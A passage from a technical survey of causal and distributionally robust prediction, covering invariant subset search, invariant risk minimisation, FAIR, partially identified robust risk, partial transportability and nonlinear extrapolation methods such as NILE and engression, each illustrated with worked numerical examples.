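In simulations by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, the subset search always selected all the covariates when the training environments did not differ. When interventions acted on one, two or three of the non-causes, it excluded those in a large share of 100 repetitions and usually kept the others. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest that users who need more caution keep all the sets that pass and report the range of their predictions. In the third row, a case with X1 = 0 and X2 = 10 would get the predictions 0 and 5,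 and the gap shows how much the prediction depends on the equation for X2.

A set can also pass because there are too few data to reject it. Suppose half the training cases are undisturbed and the other half have a random shift of X2 with variance 1. The regression on both covariates then has error variances of 0.52 and 0.68. Detecting this difference with a probability of 80% takes about 440 cases per environment, and a shift with variance 0.25 takes about 2,900. As the significance level approaches 0, every set passes and the method becomes least squares on the pooled data. If the level is so high that no set passes, the method falls back on the average of Y or, in one version, on the set that came closest to passing.

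In simulations with six covariates, 4,000 cases per environment and more than five training environments, the search predicted about as well as a regression on the true causes. It also beat the pooled regression, even with fewer environments.

### The yeast experiment

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also tested the search on the activity of 6,170 genes in yeast. The data contain 160 undisturbed samples and 1,479 samples that each have one known gene deleted. The task is to predict one gene's activity from the activity of the others.

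The researchers treated the undisturbed samples as one training environment and the deletion samples as the other. For each target gene, they first used a lasso to select the 10 most useful predictor genes. If the data included a deletion of one of these 10, they held out that sample, ran the subset search on the rest and predicted the target in the held-out sample. Each test therefore disturbs a covariate that the lasso selected.

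In 39 of the problems, the deleted gene was a cause of the target. In the other 269, it was not a cause, but its correlation with the target was so strong that the p-value was numerically zero.

| Method | Deleted gene is a cause (39) | Deleted gene is not a cause (269) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on pooled data | good | poor |
| Average of the target | poor | comparatively good |
| Subset search | reasonable | reasonable |

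Only the subset search did reasonably well in both groups. In the group of 269, large mistakes were also rarer with the search than with pooled least squares. For every ratio the researchers tried, the error of least squares exceeded that of the search by that ratio on more genes than the reverse.

The search performed about as well as a regression that used advance knowledge of which gene would be deleted and left that gene out if it was not a cause. This is encouraging, but both groups contain only problems in which a strong predictor was disturbed, and the cases in the larger group were chosen to be hard for least squares. The results do not show how often such problems arise.

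### Representations instead of subsets

Choosing a subset of the covariates makes sense when each one is a meaningful variable, such as a gene. When the covariates are the pixels of an image, no subset is likely to be invariant. Invariant risk minimisation therefore uses a representation instead, which is a function of the covariates chosen so that the same prediction rule, applied to its output, is best in every training environment.

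Solving this problem exactly is difficult, because it contains a separate minimisation for each environment. The practical version, known as IRMv1, fixes the final rule to multiplication by 1 and penalises any environment in which a different factor w would do better:

$$\min_{f}\ \sum_e R_e(f)+\lambda\sum_e\Big(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2$$

For squared error, the derivative is −2E_e[(Y − f)f]. When all means are zero, the penalty is therefore zero if the error is uncorrelated with the prediction in each environment.

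That is one equation per environment, and predictors that are not causal can satisfy it. Let Y = X1 + e, where e now has variance 2, and let X2 = γY + n, with γ = 1 in one training environment and γ = 1/3 in the other. Exactly four linear predictors then have zero penalty:

| Predictor | Average risk in training | Risk if γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 3 | 3 |
| X1 | 2 | 2 |
| (3/4)X2 | 1.5 | 127.3 |
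| X1 + X2/4 | 1.5 | 10.8 |

However large λ is, the method ranks the last two predictors above the causal one. A third training environment with another value of γ would rule out both. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* attributes many failures of invariance-based methods to training data that do not identify the invariant predictor. It cites two 2021 analyses of invariant risk minimisation, by Kamath and co-authors and by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski. Kamath and co-authors found that the practical version can generalise worse than ordinary training, even on simple problems like those that motivated the method.

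The FAIR estimator, which Gu, Fang, Bühlmann and Fan proposed in 2024, uses a stricter penalty. (The name stands for focused adversarial invariance regularisation.) If the predictor g uses the covariates in a set S, an opponent in each environment chooses a function h of the same covariates to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y-g(X_S))\,h(X_S)-\tfrac12 h(X_S)^2\big]$$

The best choice of h is the average error of g given X_S, and the maximum is half the mean square of that average error. The penalty is therefore zero only if g is the conditional mean of Y given X_S in every environment. In practice, neural networks can represent both g and h.

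FAIR rejects X1 + X2/4 because the regression of Y on both covariates differs between the two environments. It does not reject (3/4)X2 because the regression of Y on X2 alone happens to have slope 3/4 at both values of γ. Only the error variance differs, 0.75 in one environment and 2.25 in the other, so a method that compares whole distributions, like the subset search, would detect the difference. Conditions that guarantee FAIR finds the parents must exclude such coincidences.

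### The cost of searching

A full search over p covariates tests 2^p subsets. In simulations by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, it took 0.067 seconds for 6 covariates and 1.57 seconds for 10. If the time per subset stayed the same, 30 covariates would take about 19 days. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues offer two shortcuts. The lasso can first discard covariates that are irrelevant to Y. With enough data this does no harm, because the best invariant set lies within the Markov blanket of Y. Alternatively, a greedy search can add or remove one covariate at a time. It took 1.21 seconds for 30 covariates but is not guaranteed to find an invariant set.

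There may be no better algorithm for the general problem. Gu and co-authors proved in 2025 that it is NP-hard to decide whether two environments have any invariant solution other than the trivial one, even if all relations are linear. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. The result concerns the hardest instances, so fast methods may still exist for problems with extra structure, such as very few causes or very different environments.

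### Shifts in directions that training never showed

Anchor regression avoids the search because, for shifts in the directions that occurred in training, the data determine the worst-case risk even if they do not determine the causal function. For shifts in other directions, the data only put bounds on the worst-case risk, so it is partially identified.

In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2024, revised 2025), Kostin, Gnecco and Yang propose a way to choose a predictor in this situation. They assume that Y = β·X + ξ and that additive shifts change X but not β or the joint distribution of the noise. The training data identify β only along the directions of the training shifts. The *worst-case robust risk* of a predictor is its largest risk over all permitted shifts and all values of β that fit the training data. Without further assumptions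 this risk can be infinite, so the user has to supply a bound C on the length of β.

For a linear predictor with weights b, they derive the formula

$$R_0(b)\;+\;\gamma\,(\beta^S-b)^{\top}M\,(\beta^S-b)\;+\;\gamma'\big(C_{\ker}+\lVert R^{\top}b\rVert\big)^2$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- R₀(b) is the risk on undisturbed data.
- The middle term is the cost of shifts in the directions seen in training, where β^S is the part of β that the data identify, M describes these shifts and γ is their strength.
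- The last term is the cost of shifts of strength γ′ in new directions, which the matrix R lists. C_ker is the greatest possible length of the unidentified part of β.

The predictor that they propose minimises this sum.

Suppose, in the three-variable example, that the only training environment is the undisturbed one, and that X2 may later shift with second moment up to t². Let C = 1, which is the true length of the causal weights. Someone who doesn't know the causal graph cannot exclude that X2 is a cause of Y with an effect anywhere between −1 and 1. The worst-case robust risk of the weights 1 − b and b is then

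(1 − b)² + b² + t²(1 + b)²

for b ≥ 0, and the best weight on X2 is (1 − t²)/(2 + t²), or 0 if t is at least 1.

| t² | Best b if the causal graph is known | Proposed b | Worst-case robust risk, proposed | Worst-case robust risk, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 2 | 2.75 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0 | 10 | 20.75 |

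Not knowing the graph makes the best weight on X2 smaller, and the weight reaches 0 at a finite shift. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang prove in general that if the new shifts are large enough, the optimal predictor gives no weight to the directions of those shifts. But the guarantee is much weaker than the causal one. With t² = 9, the predictor X1 has a worst-case robust risk of 10 rather than 1, because X2 might be a cause of Y, in which case its shifts would also move Y and X1 would miss this. For a user who cannot tell whether X2 is a cause, even the right predictor does not guarantee constant risk.

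In this example, nothing shifted in training, so anchor regression gives the least-squares predictor for every penalty. If the training data contain some shifts but shifts in new directions appear later, the worst-case robust risk of anchor regression grows faster with γ′ than that of the proposed predictor, except when the unidentified directions carry no hidden confounding. Anchor regression is optimal only in the limit where the new shifts vanish. If all the shifts are in new directions, its risk grows at the same rate as that of pooled least squares.

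Kostin, Gnecco and Yang tested this on gene activity in single cells. For each of 28 target genes, they used the three most strongly correlated genes as covariates. They trained on undisturbed cells and cells in which one of the three had been switched off, then tested on cells in which that gene or another of the three was switched off. When all the test shifts were of the kind seen in training, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. Once a third of the test cells had a new kind of shift, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and the proposed predictor did best. Its advantage grew with the share of new shifts. These errors are averages over 84 combinations of target and training data, so they do not show the worst case for any single gene. The setting C also remains a judgement, because the data that would determine it are missing.

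### What a causal diagram adds

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2024) also studies limits on the risk in an unseen environment, but it relies on assumptions about the causal graph instead of a bound on the causal weights. The user supplies a graph that shows which variables affect which, and which equations may differ between the training environments and the new one. A quantity such as a predictor's risk is *partially transportable* if the training data and the graph together imply an upper limit on its value in the new environment.

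In one of their examples, all the variables are 0 or 1. Ten causes determine Y, except that a hidden variable flips the result in 20% of cases. A covariate W is a nearly exact copy of that hidden variable in training but pure noise in the new environment. Another covariate, Z, equals Y in 90% of cases and W in the rest. The table gives the error rates of three rules.

| Rule | Training 1 | Training 2 | New environment |
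|---|---|---|---|
| the ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| the ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z alone | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The rule that uses only the causes is stable, but Z predicts Y much better in every environment, although it is an effect of Y. Under the diagram's assumptions, the equation for Z does not change, so Z can differ from Y in at most 10% of cases, whatever happens to the causes and to W. This limit is half the causal rule's error rate, which is enough to choose Z over the causes even though the exact error rate of Z in the new environment is unknown.

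Usually such limits are harder to see. Jalaldoust and colleagues compute them by searching through models that reproduce the training data and agree with the diagram, and finding the one in which the predictor does worst. If the diagram marks an equation as unchanged between two environments, they share that part of the model. Another algorithm alternates between finding the worst model for the current predictor and improving the predictor against the models found so far. The limits can be wrong if an arrow is missing from the diagram. For example, the 10% limit above would no longer hold if there were an arrow from W's disturbance to Z's equation.

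### A few outcomes from the new environment

Sometimes the user can obtain a few outcomes from the new environment, which can help to choose among the candidates that the training data leave open. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask how many outcomes this takes. In their example, the task is to predict skin cancer in a new population from two causes of the disease, a covariate known to vary with skin tone, and a symptom whose relation to the disease may have changed. The candidate sets are then the two causes alone and the two causes plus the symptom. Each set gives a predictor fitted to the plentiful training data, and the few new cases are used only to choose between the two predictors.

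Their answer, for linear regression, depends on the margins, which are the differences in risk in the new environment between the best candidate and the others. With plenty of training data and a new covariate distribution that is not too different from the training one, margins of order log(K)/n are enough for a suitable procedure to match the best candidate, where K is the number of candidates and n is the number of new cases. The number of new cases needed for accuracy ε can then fall from order d/ε to order d, where d is the number of covariates. If the margins are smaller than log(K)/n, no algorithm can reliably benefit, even with two candidates and unlimited training data.

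The obvious procedure is to compare the candidates' errors on the new cases. In the three-variable example, suppose the candidates are X1 and X1/2 + X2/2, and X2 has a Gaussian shift with second moment t² in the new environment.

| t | Risk of X1 | Risk of X1/2 + X2/2 | New cases needed to pick the better one 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | about 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | about 92 |
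| 1.4 | 1 | 0.99 | about 80,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.75 | about 14 |

The choice is easy when X2 has not shifted or has shifted a lot. At t = 1.4 it is nearly impossible, but the wrong choice is worse by only 0.01. Kostin and colleagues likewise show that in linear causal models, large changes to the equations produce large margins, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shifts are large.

Simple comparison needs margins of order 1/√n in general, which is much more than log(K)/n. The better procedures they build on also combine candidates instead of always selecting one. At t = 1.4, the average of the two predictors puts weight 1/4 on X2 and has a risk of 0.75, well below that of either candidate. When two predictors make different errors of similar size, averaging them cancels part of the errors, so combining helps in the cases where selection is hardest.

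Kostin and colleagues also explain why invariant predictors often perform worse than ordinarily trained ones on realistic benchmarks. The training environments usually do not identify the invariant set, and even a correctly identified set can predict poorly in the test environment. A few outcomes from the test environment address both problems, but only for that environment. A predictor chosen because X2 was reliable in those few cases has no protection if X2 shifts again.

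## Nonlinear prediction outside the range of the training data

Someone who knows exactly which covariates cause Y still has to learn the causal function from data, and the data contain information about it only at covariate values that occurred. Strong interventions move the covariates to other values, and prediction at those values is called extrapolation. The causal function is still minimax there, but it is unknown.

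### Two functions that fit the same data

Suppose that every driver in the training data has a mileage X between −1 and 1, measured as a deviation from the average, and that no hidden cause affects both mileage and claims. The cost of claims is Y = f(X) + e, where e has variance 1. Consider two candidates for f:

- f(x) = x everywhere
- f(x) = x up to x = 1, and x + (x − 1)² beyond that, because very long distances tire drivers

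The candidates agree from −1 to 1, so no amount of training data can distinguish them, but at x = 3 their values are 3 and 7. If fuel becomes so cheap that everyone's mileage rises to 3, a prediction p has risk 1 + (p − 3)² under the first function and 1 + (p − 7)² under the second. The prediction p = 5 has the smallest worst-case risk, because it adds 4 under both functions and any other prediction adds more than 4 under one of them. If the second function may have any value M at x = 3, the prediction with the smallest worst-case risk is off by half the distance between M and 3, so the possible loss has no limit.

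The causal function is minimax in both models, with risk 1. The theorem for arbitrary interventions therefore holds in both, but it does not help to choose a prediction. The theorem's uncertainty set relies on the training distribution of Y given its parents. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) point out in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* that the training distribution defines the distribution of Y given X = x only for values x that can occur in training.

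### Inside and outside the support

The support of X is, roughly, the set of values that X can take. Christiansen and colleagues call a set of interventions support-reducing if X stays within its training support under every intervention in the set, and support-extending otherwise. A lottery that assigns each driver a mileage from the usual range is support-reducing, even though every usual mileage still occurs. Raising everyone's mileage by 2 is support-extending.

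Their three main results show when the training data determine the minimax predictor. All three assume, as in the previous section, that the data identify the causal function on the training support, and that either all interventions are confounding-preserving or at least one is a decoupling intervention.

| Result | Interventions | Assumption about f outside the support | Do the data determine the predictor? |
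|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 4.3 | support-reducing | none | yes |
| Proposition 4.4 | support-extending | candidates that agree on the support agree everywhere | yes |
| Proposition 4.7 | support-extending | f may be any continuous function | no |

With a decoupling intervention in the set, the causal function itself is minimax, so in the first two cases knowing it is enough. If the interventions are only confounding-preserving, the proof reconstructs what they would do:

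1. Subtract f(X) from Y to get the noise in Y, and subtract the instrument's effect from X to get the noise in X. This gives the joint distribution of the two noise terms.
2. Put these noise terms into the changed equation for X, which gives the distribution of X after the intervention.
3. Add the noise in Y to f(X) at the new values of X, which gives the distribution of Y.

The third step is where the support matters, because it needs f at the new values.

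The impossibility result follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound used earlier. Given any predictor g and a model that fits the training data, we can change the model's causal function so that it differs from g by at least h in a region outside the training support that some intervention reaches with probability p. This leaves the training distribution unchanged, but under the intervention the mean squared difference D between g and the causal function is at least ph². The risk of g is then at least (√D − σ)², where σ² is the variance of the noise in Y, while the causal function still has risk σ². Since h can be arbitrarily large, so can the gap between the two risks.

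With several covariates, an intervention can produce combinations of values outside the support of the training data even if each covariate stays within its own range. In the three-variable example, suppose X1 lies between −3 and 3, and e and n lie between −1 and 1. Then X1 = 3 and X2 = −5 both occur in training, but never together, and shuffling X2 produces such pairs. They cause no problem if we know that X2 is not a cause of Y, because f then depends only on X1. Otherwise, we have to estimate f as a function of both covariates, and we need its value at pairs that never occurred in training.

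The two conditions that make the causal function minimax differ in whether they take covariates outside their usual range. Drawing a covariate at random from its usual values removes its dependence on its causes but keeps it within that range. Unlimited shifts can move a covariate beyond any bounded range, and the optimality result for them covers only linear predictors, which extrapolate by definition.

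The function that relates an anchor to the covariates can also be unknown. Suppose f is linear and the fuel vouchers, which were all small in training, become much larger. If the vouchers may affect mileage through any continuous function, nobody knows how far mileage will move. Christiansen and colleagues show (Proposition 4.9) that, if there is also a hidden common cause, every predictor except the causal function can then do arbitrarily badly. They conclude that methods such as anchor regression extend to nonlinear models only under strong restrictions on the function from anchor to covariates. Uncertainty about how far X will move is therefore a reason to prefer the causal function, but that reason is weaker when f itself is uncertain.

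### Linear models extrapolate by assumption

Earlier tables gave the predictor X1 a risk of 1 even when X1 shifted by 10. This is correct only because the example assumes Y = X1 + e at every value of X1. That assumption cannot be checked with the training data, because both candidate functions above are exactly linear between −1 and 1 and would pass any test for linearity.

The problem is easy to miss with Gaussian covariates, because their support is the whole real line and no shift can leave it. But a finite sample covers only part of that line. Among 1,000 drivers with Gaussian mileage, the chance that any lies more than five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3,500.

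Linear functions, polynomials of a fixed degree, and differentiable functions that continue as straight lines outside the support all satisfy the assumption of Proposition 4.4. But the proposition concerns unlimited data, and small errors inside the range of the training data can grow quickly outside it. Suppose that a fitted polynomial is within 0.01 of the true one everywhere between −1 and 1. At x = 3 the error can reach 0.03 if both are linear, 0.17 if they are quadratic, 0.99 if they are cubic and 34 if they have degree 5.

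A weaker assumption is that f is never steeper than some known slope K. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if all the interventions are decoupling ones, any predictor in this class that matches f on the support has a worst-case risk at most 4δ²K² above the lowest possible, where δ is the greatest distance of the new values from the support. In the example, δ is 2 and the second candidate has a slope of 5 at x = 3. With K = 5, the bound is 400, because f(3) can lie anywhere between −9 and 11, so two functions in the class can differ by 20 there. Predicting f(1) = 1, the middle of this interval, limits the extra risk to 100. Random forests and other tree-based methods do this automatically, because they predict a constant beyond the last training value.

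### Learning a curve from an instrument

When a hidden common cause affects X and Y, the causal function f has to be learned from an instrument even within the range of the training data. The control-function approach also works for nonlinear functions. It regresses Y on X and V, the part of X that the instrument does not explain. The regression has the form f(X) + h(V), where h(V) is the best estimate of the noise in Y from V. Because the two terms are added, they can be combined for pairs of X and V values that never occurred together, provided that each value occurred separately.

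A coin toss is enough to identify the slope if f is a straight line, but identifying a curve requires an instrument that varies more. Suppose the coin toss adds 1 to mileage or subtracts 1 from it. We then observe f(v + 1) + h(v) for drivers with a voucher and f(v − 1) + h(v) for the others. If we add to f any function g that repeats every 2 units, and subtract g(v + 1) from h(v), neither expression changes, because g(v + 1) = g(v − 1). The coin toss therefore can't distinguish between these curves. Vouchers of many different sizes remove this ambiguity.

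Christiansen and colleagues propose a method called NILE, for "nonlinear intervention-robust linear extrapolator". It estimates f for one covariate X with one instrument A:

1. Let a and b be the smallest and largest training values of X. Between them, write f as a weighted sum of k smooth, overlapping bumps (a B-spline basis). The experiments use k = 50.
2. Make k instruments out of A by applying k similar bump functions to it, since k weights need at least k instruments.
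3. Choose the weights that minimise the squared error, plus λ times the part of the error that the instruments can predict, plus γ times the total squared curvature of f.
4. Set the smoothness penalties by cross-validation. Then set λ to the smallest value at which a test at the 5% level no longer detects a relation between the errors and A, and multiply γ by 1 + λ.
5. Outside the interval from a to b, continue f as a straight line with the slope it has at the nearer end.

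At λ = 0 this is ordinary regression, and as λ grows it approaches two-stage least squares. The penalties are necessary because two-stage least squares with as many instruments as cases reduces to ordinary regression. Suppose that f continues as a line outside the range of the training data and that A is informative enough. Then, for fixed smoothness settings, the method's worst-case risk converges to the lowest possible over any set of interventions that includes a decoupling one and keeps the second moments of X bounded.

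In the simulations, A, a hidden cause H and the other noise terms were uniform between −1 and 1, and Y = f(X) + 0.3H + 0.2e, so the true f has a risk of 0.043. Each sample had 200 cases. For each of several strengths of the hidden cause, the researchers drew 100 functions that are linear outside the central 90% of X values. They then set X to values as far out as 2 and recorded each method's worst risk.

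- **Ordinary regression, continued as a line.** It did as well as NILE without a hidden cause and worse as the hidden cause grew stronger. In the strongest case, X is large only if H is large, so with unlimited data the regression would be too high by 0.3 at the largest training value and by about 0.41 at x = 2. This adds 0.17 to the risk of 0.043.
- **A nonparametric instrumental-variable method.** It was slightly better than NILE inside the range but much worse outside it.
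- **NILE.** The average λ rose from 0.015 without a hidden cause to 2.4 and then 5.1 with stronger ones. When the instrument had no effect on X, NILE gave the same result as ordinary regression, so it avoided the large errors that weak instruments often cause.

These functions satisfy NILE's assumption by construction. In a further test, the researchers let f curve outside the central range, with curvature drawn between −κ and κ for κ up to 4. NILE's errors grew with the curvature, but its linear extrapolation still did better than the alternatives. If NILE estimated f perfectly up to the largest of 200 training values, about 1.37, a curvature of 4 would make its prediction at x = 2 wrong by about 0.8 and add about 0.6 to the risk. The method extends to several covariates in principle, but the computation becomes heavy even for a few.

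### Bounds from the slopes seen in training

Pfister and Bühlmann fix an order q and assume that, in every direction, the q-th derivative of f stays everywhere between its smallest and largest values on the training support. From this they derive an interval for f(x) at a new x. For q = 1, each training point x0 gives an upper limit, which is f(x0) plus the distance to x times the largest slope on the support in the direction from x0 to x. Using the smallest slope instead gives a lower limit. The interval runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit. For larger q, the limits include extra terms from Taylor's theorem.

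Pfister and Bühlmann prove that every function that matches f on the support and obeys the assumption lies in these intervals. If the covariates have a bounded domain, such functions come arbitrarily close to the ends, so the intervals cannot be narrower. Inside the support, each interval contains only f(x), so the method changes nothing where no extrapolation takes place. The method can adjust any existing nonparametric estimate, and Pfister and Bühlmann give an estimator of the intervals that converges to them as the sample size grows.

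The interval depends on q, and the data cannot determine which q is right. Suppose f(x) = x², with training values of x from −1 to 1. The slopes there run from −2 to 2, so the interval for f(3) at q = 1 is from −3 to 5, which misses the true value of 9. At q = 2, the interval contains only the true value, because the second derivative is 2 everywhere. But if the true function continued as a straight line from x = 1, its value at 3 would be 5, and the q = 2 interval would miss it.

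The width of the interval also measures how much a prediction extrapolates, but it can be zero even when extrapolating is risky. In the driver example, every slope in training is 1, so with unlimited data the interval for f(3) is the single value 3. The assumption rules out the second candidate, whose slope rises to 5.

### Noise that reaches beyond the range

In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) obtain information about f outside the training range by adding the noise before applying the nonlinear function, so that Y = g(X + η) replaces Y = g(X) + η. For example, if X is the mileage in the insured car and η is the distance the same person drives in other cars, both as deviations from the average, then claims depend on the total distance the person drives.

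Suppose that X goes up to 1 and η lies between −2 and 2. Drivers with X = 1 have totals between −1 and 3. If g is the straight line, none costs more than 3, but if g is the curve, some cost up to 7. The median cost at each X is the same under both functions, so a method that estimates only the median cannot distinguish them. Engression therefore fits a neural network to the whole distribution of Y given X, minimising a score that is lowest, on average, when the fitted distribution is the true one.

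Shen and Meinshausen prove several results for a single covariate:

- If g is strictly increasing or decreasing and the noise has no limit, the training data determine the distribution of Y at every x. With noise added after g, the same assumptions leave the distribution completely open.
- If the noise is symmetric and never exceeds η_max in magnitude, engression recovers g up to η_max beyond the largest training value. This requires that the true g be nonlinear and that the model be correct. More noise therefore allows predictions further out.
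- The conditional mean, which has the lowest squared error, is harder to recover than the median. At x = 3 it depends on g up to 5, but the data reveal g only up to 3. If the noise is uniform and the slope of g is at most L, the remaining uncertainty about the mean is L/2, compared with 2L for least squares.

When the noise is inside g, the spread of Y grows where g is steep, so the risk of the causal predictor changes when an intervention moves X. The results for additive noise therefore do not apply, including the one that needs only a single decoupling intervention. The model also assumes that η is independent of X, which rules out a hidden common cause of X and Y.

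The data cannot fully confirm this model, because drivers with X = 1 and a cost of 7 may have driven far in other cars or had expensive accidents. Even if the noise enters after g, engression can still give a usable answer. Shen and Meinshausen show this for quadratic functions when X has only two training values. The estimate converges to the straight line through the average outcomes at those two values. If the true function is x + x² and the training values are 1 and 2, this line predicts 10 at x = 3, where the true value is 12.

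A test on air-quality data compared engression with least-squares regression at predicting the concentration of one pollutant from another. The training data covered only the lowest quarter of the predictor's values, and the test was repeated ten times for networks of three to nine layers. Engression followed the data for some distance beyond the training range and then diverged moderately. Networks with the same structure trained by least squares gave widely scattered predictions immediately outside the range, and the scatter was greater for deeper networks.

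### Representations in which interventions act linearly

Another approach is to find a transformation of the covariates that makes extrapolation linear. Rep4Ex (Saengkyongam et al., 2023) predicts the effect of actions A outside their training range. According to Sola et al., it assumes that the actions enter a linear causal model of hidden features Z, and that the noise in this model can take any value. A neural network recovers Z from the covariates, up to rescaling, rotation and other affine changes.

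Here too, noise makes the extrapolation possible. Suppose that Z = A + V, where A was −1 or 1 in training and V is standard Gaussian noise. The training data contain no cases with A = 3, but they do contain values of Z around 3, because 2.3% of the cases with A = 1 had a Z above 3. Only about 1 in 31,000 cases with A = 1 had a Z above 5, so the method needs more data the further the new action lies from the old ones.

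Sola and colleagues (2025) adapt the idea to bounded shifts in a method called CIRRL. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs the covariates, to produce compressed features that are Gaussian in each environment. They then apply DRIG, the method for linear models described earlier, to those features. If the noise and the disturbances have Gaussian or similarly shaped (elliptical) distributions, and the average disturbance affects Y only through the features, the resulting predictor is minimax among all predictors with finite mean square, linear or not. The proof assumes that the learned transformation is correct at every value of X, including values that do not occur in the training data.

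In the simulation, two hidden features generated ten covariates, with 2,000 cases in each of five environments. CIRRL had lower errors on shifted data than ordinary training or invariant risk minimisation. Its advantage held when the new features came from a chi-squared distribution, which the theorem does not cover. On the single-cell data used to test DRIG, CIRRL was again generally more accurate, particularly for large γ, and its performance levelled off once γ exceeded 10. The comparison omits DRIG on the untransformed covariates, so it does not show how much the nonlinear transformation contributes.

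### Causal and non-causal predictors outside the range

An effect of Y can predict Y better than a cause of Y does when the cause takes values outside its training range. Let Y = f(X1) + e and X2 = Y + n, where e and n are Gaussian noise with variance 1. Suppose that the training values of X1 run from −1 to 1, that f(x) = x on this range, and that an intervention then sets X1 to 3. The table gives the risks if f stays linear, if it bends upwards like the second candidate, and if it bends upwards and X2 also shifts by 10.

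| Predictor | f continues as a line | f bends | f bends, X2 shifted by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 17 | 17 |
| X1/2 + X2/2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| X2 | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| the true f(X1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An error in extrapolating f has the same consequences as a shift in Y's own equation, here a shift of (3 − 1)² = 4. An undisturbed effect of Y, such as X2, protects against these shifts. This protection is limited, because X2 also reaches values that were rare in training, where its relation to Y may differ. For example, if a garage caps its invoices, the relation changes at high values.

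With a hidden common cause, which predictor is better also depends on why X is outside the training range. In the earlier mileage example, with causal slope 1, regression slope 1.5 and Gaussian noise, consider a driver with a mileage of 3. If the driver chose this mileage, the hidden cause is probably high too, and the regression has risk 1.5, compared with 3.75 for the causal function. If a lottery assigned the mileage, the regression has risk 4.25 and the causal function has risk 2. Both calculations assume that the relation stays linear outside the training range.

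There is little evidence from real or simulated data. In the simulations of Christiansen and colleagues, the causal function predicted better than ordinary regression outside the range, but both used the same single covariate, and none of the simulations included an effect of Y. The nonlinear simulation of Kühne and colleagues did include one, and the stable blanket kept its advantage over the parents even when the opponent exploited errors in the fitted function. Christiansen and colleagues also suspect that part of NILE's advantage under strong hidden causes comes from its heavier smoothing, which made the fit slightly worse inside the range and better outside it. Predictors that are not causal can be smoothed in the same way.
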